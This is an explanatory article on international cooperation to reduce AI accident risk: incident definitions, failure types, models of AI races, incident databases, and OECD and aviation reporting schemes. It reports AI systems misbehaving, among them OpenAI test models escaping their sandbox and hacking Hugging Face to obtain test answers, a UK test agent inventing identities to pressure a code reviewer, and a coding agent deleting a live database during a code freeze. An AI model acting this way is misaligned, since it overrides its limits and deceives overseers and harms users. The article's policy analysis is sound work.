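# International cooperation on AI accident risk: information sharing, safety research funding and standards

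## What AI accidents are and what governments have been urged to do

An AI accident is unintended harm that results from the failure or unexpected behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The harm may be small, as when a program deletes files its owner needed, or it may include deaths. Developers supply the same few advanced systems to users in many countries, so one flaw can cause accidents in several places at once, and each government may see only part of the damage. Governments, companies and researchers cooperate internationally to reduce this risk through arrangements such as shared accident records, warnings between governments, public funding of safety research, and common standards and tests.

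*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, made an early case for such arrangements. It explained how AI systems fail, listed the conditions that make failures more likely, and made four recommendations to the US government.

### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that also compiles a public monitor of AI incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical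 infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property (including a company's financial losses), communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which could have become accidents but caused no serious harm. A serious incident involves a death or comparably grave harm, though Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious, and legal thresholds differ. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, common definitions give regulators in different countries the same reference points. These definitions also underlie the OECD's common format for incident reports.

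"Incident" is a broader term than "accident" because the OECD counts intentional misuse as a form of use. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as committing fraud with a cloned voice. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, classifies loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, and puts malicious use in a separate category.

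### Accident or misuse?

Whether an incident is an accident or misuse depends on intent, which investigators may learn late. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had stolen credentials and accessed some of its internal data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as running programs or visiting websites. The company did not know which model had powered the agent, and it reported the matter to the police. Four days later an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), still attributed the event to "malfunction or misuse".

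On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The break-in was an accident, as the company had meant to confine the models to an isolated environment. They found a way out to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and went to get them. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's co-founder had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. Only OpenAI's own inquiry established where the agent came from.

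A deliberate act can also be mistaken for an accident. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball or video games. A well-known technology investor thought it looked like a bug from a recent software patch. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI then said an employee had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Part of the incident may still have been accidental. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended.

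*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET study of cases from the nonprofit AI Incident Database, treats intent as a spectrum. Many harms fall between deliberate and unforeseeable because a developer was negligent or disregarded an obvious danger. Outsiders can rarely see how a company reached its decisions, so the study classes harms as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. The OpenAI accident is hard to classify because nobody at the company wanted the break-in, yet it had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. A reporting scheme that accepted only confirmed accidents would have excluded Hugging Face's report in the days when other companies most needed the warning.

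### Three kinds of failure

Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three types, borrowed from safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They illustrate each type with invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real events.

A robustness failure occurs when unusual or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, called training data, and become unreliable when the conditions of use differ from those examples, even subtly. Engineers call this difference distributional shift. In one hypothetical scenario, millions of Americans use a phone app to check for early signs of skin cancer. The app did very well in its developer's field tests, but a few years later researchers notice thousands of additional late-stage diagnoses among Black patients, and hundreds of deaths. An inquiry finds that the developer had trained and tested the app mainly on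 data from northern Europe, so it performed much worse on dark skin. Attackers can exploit the same fragility. The brief cites an experiment in which researchers made computer vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them.

In a failure of specification, the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its designer or operator intended, often because no simple rule captures everything they care about. In the brief's hypothetical example, managers at a chip factory tell their control software in plain language to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter. The software sends commands that overheat and destroy the six machines that print the chips, each worth over $100 million. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it never has an outage. This is reward hacking, in which a system meets the objective as written but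 defeats its purpose. The OpenAI models did much the same when they tried to get the solutions to a test they were supposed to solve themselves.

A failure of assurance occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Engineers could exhaustively test or mathematically analyse many older kinds of automation, but modern AI systems have too many possible states for that, and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Operators also come to trust a system that is usually right. In the brief's example, New York hospitals use software to direct ambulances. It performs well for two months, but on 1 January it starts sending calls from the whole city to a few hospitals in Queens, and patients die in the traffic outside. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but do nothing, because earlier decisions that looked strange turned out well.

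These types of failure can occur together. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of assurance as well as of specification, because the barriers around the test did not hold.

### What makes accidents likelier

Arnold and Toner name five risk factors, which they inferred from earlier accidents with AI and other technologies. They did not measure how much each factor adds to the risk.

The first risk factor they list is competitive pressure. A company or an army that fears falling behind is more likely to deploy a faulty system or cut short its testing. Their example, which involves no machine learning, is the 737 MAX, an airliner Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. Complexity adds to the risk because an error in one component spreads to others that depend on it, and engineers struggle to trace it. Speed adds to the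 risk when a system acts before its operators can notice a problem. Untrained or distracted users may also trust a system too much, and simple question-and-answer interfaces make this more likely by hiding how error-prone the software is.

The remaining factor is the number of copies in use. If every car in a driverless fleet relies on the same image-recognition program, a flaw in that program can make any of them crash. Ten different programs would probably fail at different times and places.

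### Why accidents cross borders

That last factor is also the clearest reason AI accidents concern more than one country. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and in some countries more than half the population uses AI. A defect in a widely used model is therefore present in many countries at once. The developer may answer to a regulator in one country while the first clear signs of trouble appear in another. The skin-cancer scenario follows this pattern, with European data and American patients.

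Harm can also spread through networks and markets. In another of the brief's scenarios, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, which then shows a huge surplus of electricity. Within seconds, a utility's trading software shuts down several power plants, and a whole region loses power. Where neighbouring countries connect their grids or trade on the same exchanges, such a failure could cross borders. Harm can cross borders even more easily through computer networks. OpenAI later found that during the July 2026 accident its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services.

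The gravest possibility is that one state mistakes another's malfunction for an attack. The brief describes a hypothetical American missile-defence system that can fire interceptors by itself. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare that the software mistakes for a series of missile launches, and the system fires its interceptors. Chinese radar detects them, and commanders in China conclude that they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. Precedents include a 1983 false alarm in a Soviet early-warning computer, which the officer on duty did not believe.

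No AI system has caused such an exchange, and the scenario requires a government to give software authority to launch. But the confusion in it is realistic. Even after examining more than 17,000 recorded actions, Hugging Face's security staff mistook a malfunction for a hostile campaign until the company responsible came forward. Two friendly companies could clear that up within days. Rival governments in a crisis would have less time and less reason to believe each other's explanations. This is the main argument for an alert channel, an agreed line for quick warnings, between states such as the US and China.

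Many accidents have only local effects. The failure of the ambulance software would be for New York to handle, and international cooperation would help only if other cities used the same product or could learn from the inquiry.

### The four recommendations

Arnold and Toner expected better technology and consumer demand to make AI somewhat safer, but doubted that these would be enough without government action. They first argued that the government should help industry share reports of accidents and near misses, because making AI safer requires knowing when and how it fails. They pointed to the US database of aviation accidents and to the centres through which companies and government exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Because companies have reasons not to disclose failures, they suggested confidentiality for commercially sensitive details and common reporting standards, and raised the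 option of making some disclosures compulsory.

The case for funding safety research was that government and industry were spending billions of dollars a year on AI research and development, and almost none of it went to safety. Federal money had earlier helped produce the cryptography behind secure communication and the sensors in airbags, and the brief recommended similar investment in robustness, specification and assurance. Congress had already called for research into "trustworthy AI" in the defence authorisation act for 2021, but did not make clear how much money would follow.

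The brief noted that there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a working system for accident risk. It proposed a National AI Testbed, funded by Congress and built by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. This digital platform would provide standard datasets, code and test environments that public agencies and companies could use to stress-test their systems before relying on them.

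The recommendation to work across borders is the least developed of the four. It rests mainly on American interest, because US safety efforts would achieve more with the support of allies' research capacity and market power. Arnold and Toner suggested starting with research alliances, the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD. They added that accident prevention might offer a way to engage China, which faces the same risks. They did not say what the US should share with a rival or withhold from it, or who would pay for joint work.

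### What has changed since 2021

The 2021 brief addressed policymakers in Washington and described the AI of its time. Most of the systems it imagined did one job, such as reading images or routing ambulances. Such systems still cause harm. Hoffmann found in 2025 that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and the brief warned that old models might stay in service for decades.

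General-purpose agents have caused other kinds of accidents. Some are mundane. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. In other cases, agents have behaved like attackers. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. According to Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, the agent invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Bengio and colleagues note that because agents act on their own, people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

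Arnold and Toner hoped that the proposed testbed would catch most reward hacking before systems reached the real world. But the accidents in the OpenAI and UK cases began during tests, so a testing programme now needs secure containment. It must also protect the test answers, since the models that entered Hugging Face were looking for them. Test results have become harder to trust as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

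## When sharing safety knowledge lowers risk and when it raises it

Proposals to share safety knowledge between countries assume that developers who know more about preventing failures will have fewer accidents, but this may not happen if developers use the extra safety to move faster. Economists call this risk compensation: when an activity becomes safer, people take more risks and lose some or all of the benefit.

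### A simple example

Suppose a developer's probability of causing an accident is r times v, where v is the speed at which it chooses to build and release more powerful systems, and r is the risk per unit of speed. With r at 0.02 and v at 5, the probability is 10%. A foreign laboratory then shares a technique that cuts r to 0.01. If the developer keeps its speed at 5, the probability falls to 5%. If it speeds up to 12, the probability rises to 12%. Sharing the technique lowers the risk only if the developer's speed stays below 10.

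More generally, if risk per unit falls from r₁ to r₂ and speed rises from v₁ to v₂, accidents become more likely when v₂/v₁ is greater than r₁/r₂. Halving the risk per unit therefore raises the accident probability only if the developer more than doubles its speed. At a speed of 8, the developer would lose part of the safety gain, but an accident would still be less likely than at the start.

The example covers one developer, but shared knowledge may reach many. If ten developers each start with a 10% risk of an accident, all receive the technique and only one increases its speed to 12, the expected number of accidents falls from 1 to 0.57. The example also counts all accidents as equally bad, although a faster developer may reach more powerful systems sooner, and failures of those systems may do more harm. Multiplying r by v works only for small probabilities, and real risk may rise more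 than in proportion to speed. The example also leaves out why a developer would choose a speed of 12.

### Do people take more risk when technology becomes safer?

The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* explains how safety work could fail to reduce danger even without competition between companies. It models a single AI company that values capable systems but would lose everything in a catastrophe. If safety work doubles, the company can double its system's capability without adding to the danger. A company that considers a world without AI as bad as the catastrophe does this, so the danger stays the same. If the company thinks a world without AI would be better than a catastrophe, which is probably the more common view, safety work can increase the danger, because such a company deploys nothing while the technology is very unsafe and starts deploying once the risk looks tolerable.

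These results assume that extra capability is always worth having. Where the gains from capability level off, early safety work can cause more accidents by making a technology usable, and later safety work reduces them. The post gives aviation as an example. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash.

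The evidence on driving is less encouraging. The post cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. It also cites research on NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, where evidence for a large effect is apparently especially strong. A racing driver who goes slightly faster has a much better chance of winning, while an airline pilot gains little from recklessness. By that reasoning, AI developers would compensate most when a small lead is very valuable. They may also have less reason than drivers to limit the risks they take, because many of the victims of their accidents are outsiders.

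Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, may be an example of risk compensation in AI. It makes models more reliable, and the post conjectures that this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The post leaves open whether the effect is large or small in AI.

### Methods, accident reports and capabilities

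The effect of sharing also depends on what developers share. A safety method, such as a training technique or a design for a secure test environment, lowers the danger for anyone who adopts it. In the example above, it reduces r, but adopters may then raise v. Some safety methods also make systems more powerful, an effect known as capability spillover.

A report that an accident happened can correct a developer's view of the danger, though it does not by itself make the technology safer. A developer that believes r is 0.01 when it is 0.02 is taking twice the risk it intended, and news of someone else's accident may persuade it to slow down. The race models described below leave out this effect because they assume competitors already know how dangerous the technology is. Their findings about the risks of shared information therefore do not apply directly to accident reports.

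When competitors learn how capable a developer's systems are, they can tell how close the race is. This can make them give up or try harder.

The same announcement can lower some risks and raise others. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it warned other companies that the barriers around a test can fail, but it also showed competitors how good its models were at hacking. A reporting scheme could limit the second effect by collecting the cause of a failure and the remedy, but not the model's test scores.

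### Knowing how strong a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

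A team receives 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system succeeds, it receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

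For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both. A team that knows neither capability cannot tell whether cutting precautions would change the result, so it does not cut them, but a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions, but one that is ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if it wins.

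Openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is lower and capability matters less than willingness to take risks. With enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both. The risk is lowest, at 50%, if neither team knows either capability. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that sharing technologies or discoveries could help build trust, but noted that secrecy about capabilities could get in the way.

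The finding that knowledge is dangerous applies to knowledge about capabilities, since the teams in the model have no safety methods to share. It also depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, that each team chooses its precautions without being able to respond to the others' choices, and that the teams cannot make agreements.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the first of these assumptions. In their model of two competing states, luck also matters, and decisiveness is how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. When capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut precautions to get ahead if they find they are close. Openness raises the overall risk only in very decisive races. In one set of simulations with high enmity,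 it became riskier than secrecy at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, hoping that the US would give up competing. The US Air Force believed the US was far behind, and the country rushed to build missiles. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the US had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented that race. But information can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly demonstrated Soviet progress and led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The model also leaves out spying, voluntary disclosure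 and agreements between states.

### Sharing safety research with a rival

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a risky technology as their knowledge of it grows. In each round, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it knows enough, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

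In one numerical case, one state starts ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if its rival catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version, making a disaster more likely over the whole race. Where the model allows several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the least risk, so these thresholds describe the best case.

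When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using the dangerous version of a technology already, so making it safer is more likely to help. A small safety advance could therefore do more good between bitter enemies than between mild competitors, leaving aside the security risks of research with a rival. Stafford and colleagues, who had mainly military technology in mind, suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger substantially, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safe enough that states prefer it.

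A state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may be especially reckless when enmity is high. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. Governments and companies may behave differently from people playing a game.

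Sharing can also be part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to the pact without outside enforcement. In the earlier example, such a bargain is meant to limit v while sharing knowledge.

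### Rivals that can watch and respond

Several models published in 2026 let competitors observe one another and react, which changes the case for openness. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, then once the risk is high enough, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will do the same. If detection is too slow, both may continue until disaster. But when the firms have only moderate trust in each other, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Detection then has to become faster still before stopping early is a stable outcome again.

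A second model by the same economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), covers firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and firms risk disaster only when their technology gets ahead of it. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that stays within the safe limit gives up less growth. Suppose the risk of disaster beyond the limit is constant at 0.45 per unit of time. With the paper's illustrative profit figures, lasting restraint is impossible if safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. At 80% of that speed, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium.

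By contrast, making it less dangerous to exceed the limit favours racing. A shared discovery could therefore help or harm, depending on whether it extends what developers can do safely or makes recklessness less dangerous. Some discoveries may do both. Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a single decisive race, knowing that a rival is close encourages corner-cutting, but in a longer race the same knowledge lets each side check that the other is holding back.

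*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers a more radical form of openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes its capability findings. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative calculation, that pace stretches an 18-month period of very rapid progress to 69 months. Real publication falls well short of this because it comes late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what others publish.

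### The case for cooperation

Competitors may still be able to agree on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describes responsible development as a collective action problem. All companies might prefer that everyone be careful, yet each may cut corners if it expects the others to. They can agree to be careful and keep competing on products and research.

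Companies have more reason to cooperate when they trust one another, when they all benefit greatly from caution, and when they would all suffer badly if nobody were careful. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cutting corners alone. Suppose a company's payoff is 4 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 3 if only it cuts corners, and 2 if both cut corners. Being careful is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If shared safety tools raise the payoff from being careful alone to 1, the threshold falls to one-half. Sharing safety methods can therefore encourage restraint, an effect that a model with a single developer leaves out.

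Trust is still necessary. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Askell and colleagues recommend working together on shared research problems, increasing outside oversight, strengthening incentives to meet safety standards and correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that it may not. They also point out that drug companies have reasons to hurry but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. This is most likely because regulation, legal liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive.

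Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compared two American examples and report that experts generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose penalties. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well AI developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

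Gan objects that cooperation on safety may not slow AI development. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model the accord does not slow the companies down, because each still gains as much from speeding up. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on research lowers it to about 4%. The starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the actual danger.

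## Shared records of accidents and near misses

An accident report can make other developers more careful only if someone writes it, checks it and puts it where they will read it. Aviation has had systems to do this for decades. Public records of AI accidents also exist, but the people who run them rely mainly on press reports because companies and governments have shared little of what they know.

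### From event to lesson

On 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial service in Toyooka, Japan, a driverless bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and struck a stone wall. No one was injured. The city suspended the service, published a notice and promised to announce the cause once it was known. Editors at the AI Incident Database then listed the accident as Incident 1825 and republished the city's notice.

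This accident was easy to notice, because the bus had a safety officer and passengers on board. Harm that builds up slowly, like the missed diagnoses in Arnold and Toner's skin-cancer scenario, may appear only in statistics years later. People who do notice a problem often tell only the company that sold them the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told a retailer or service provider 81% of the time, and a government agency only 10% of the time.

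Someone then has to check the report and classify it. The bus operator can examine the vehicle, while the database's editors depend on what the city publishes. Finally, other operators have to read about the accident and act on what they learn. Toyooka stopped its own buses, but if a company elsewhere checks similar vehicles, the public may never hear of it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined responses to incidents using 9,705 entries from three databases, but it could cover only responses that organisations, courts, regulators or journalists had made public.

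### Two public records

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept making the same mistakes. Members of the public submit reports, mostly press articles, according to Dixon and Frase (2024) in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Editors, some of them volunteers, review the reports and group those about the same event under a single incident number. The database held 547 incidents in September 2023, and by mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828.

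Accidents make up only part of the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Vehicles, robots and other machines accounted for 18, including a delivery robot that reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter because it failed to detect the glass. Another 19 involved errors in formal records, such as invented citations in court filings.

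Atherton warns against reading these numbers as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 incidents come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Media outside Kosovo had largely ignored these events, so his search filled a gap in the record, but it also made Kosovo look unusually prone to AI incidents.

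The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of editors to find and classify events in the news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a news service, scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and check that classification against the individual articles. Another model writes a summary and labels the type of harm, the country and the people affected. The OECD does not independently verify the facts, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of the world's incidents.

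On 3 December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. The totals are hard to compare, partly because the OECD's software counts many warnings as hazards. None of the nine entries then dated 2 December was an accident. Five recorded warnings, including one by Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction. The other four concerned two disputes over training data, a cyberattack, and Chinese companies' use of American chips. A researcher looking for near misses in the monitor would have to filter out speeches and interviews.

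Relying on press reports distorts both records. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that news-based databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widespread harms. Large companies in English-speaking countries also receive disproportionate attention, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

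Press attention changes over time, so even trends can mislead. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, shows that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has risen. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the press may also have shifted its coverage from ordinary malfunctions to deepfakes.

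### The OECD's common reporting form

Databases with different categories are hard to combine. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a form that any country could use while keeping its own laws. They collected 88 possible fields from the OECD's system for classifying AI, its product recall portal, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database.

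Ten criteria made the final list because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. Perset and colleagues added 19 more that they judged to supply essential details missing from the ten. The 29 criteria fall into eight dimensions: basic facts about the report, details of the harm, people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, the system's task and output, and other information. The selection left out much of the technical detail, keeping only one of the ten candidate criteria about data and three of the 15 about the model.

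Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory. A real accident illustrates how they work. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, describe how a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. It did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. A customer reporting the accident might have completed the mandatory fields like this:

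| Mandatory field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Coding agent deletes live database |
| Description | A Replit agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Direct cause |
| Who is submitting the report | A user of the AI system |
| Supporting material | Screenshots and a press article |
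| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic or property |

Even this much would help prevent double counting. Wei and Heim mention what appears to be the same accident but describe it as the deletion of all of a company's code, so someone comparing the two accounts could easily count them as separate events.

The date, the country, and the names of the AI system and its developer are all optional. If the customer left them blank and wrote a vaguer description, a foreign government could not tell whether its own agencies used the same product. Yet requiring every report to name the system would exclude victims who do not know which system was involved. When Hugging Face first reported its break-in, it could not name the model behind it. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that a testing firm's agents had tried to exploit Epoch AI's website, but it did not name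 the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

The form also records little about cause. "Direct cause" means that the agent deleted the database, but does not explain why it could. The code freeze may have been a technical lock that failed or only an instruction that the agent ignored. The agent may have had more access than it needed, or a person may have approved the command by mistake. The remedy depends on the cause. Customers in other countries could restrict their own agents at once if the problem was too much access, but may have to wait for the developer to fix a model that tends to ignore instructions.

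Optional fields cover the training data, the model, the system's autonomy and the steps needed to reproduce the failure, but no field covers an agent's permissions or the safeguards around it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs and details of the system and its tools as the main evidence investigators need, and notes that public databases do not collect them. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that some regions or industries may need further guidelines on causes.

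Adding fields to incident records would solve only part of the problem. Kumar and colleagues record an agent's role, autonomy and tools, how the event began and what happened to the safeguards, and they mark anything the sources leave out as missing. They found so little public information about agents' access rights and how well safeguards performed that they left both out of their statistical analysis. Usually only the developer or the customer has that information.

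### Who has taken up the framework

In spring 2025 the OECD asked the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, to turn the framework into an international standard. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements. The draft explicitly includes near misses and is due for completion in October 2027. It covers only the contents of a report, not which events people should report, who should report them or to whom.

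McGregor writes that the framework also prompted work at ETSI, a European standards organisation. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, and says it aims to align its approach with the framework. In September 2025, the OECD was still developing its own plan to let people submit reports directly to its monitor.

Most shared records of AI accidents and near misses are still drafts or plans. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would each keep records and share them, but wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened as he had hoped. Other fields have working examples. The OECD's product-recall portal combines notices from 47 jurisdictions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate international reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

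### How aviation persuades people to report

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make. The table lists these choices for the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which many people regard as the best example of voluntary reporting.

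| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives reports | Workers, companies, users, victims, governments and others | People in aviation report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger developed | A flaw, a flaw in real conditions, a near miss or actual harm | Mainly flaws and near misses |
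| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing |

A pilot who misunderstands an instruction and almost taxies onto a runway where another aircraft is landing may be the only person who notices. That pilot has little reason to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. The FAA therefore handed the reporting system for such incidents to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes details that could identify the pilot, combines reports about the same event and alerts the industry to hazards.

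With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone. It also generally waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations that people report promptly. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

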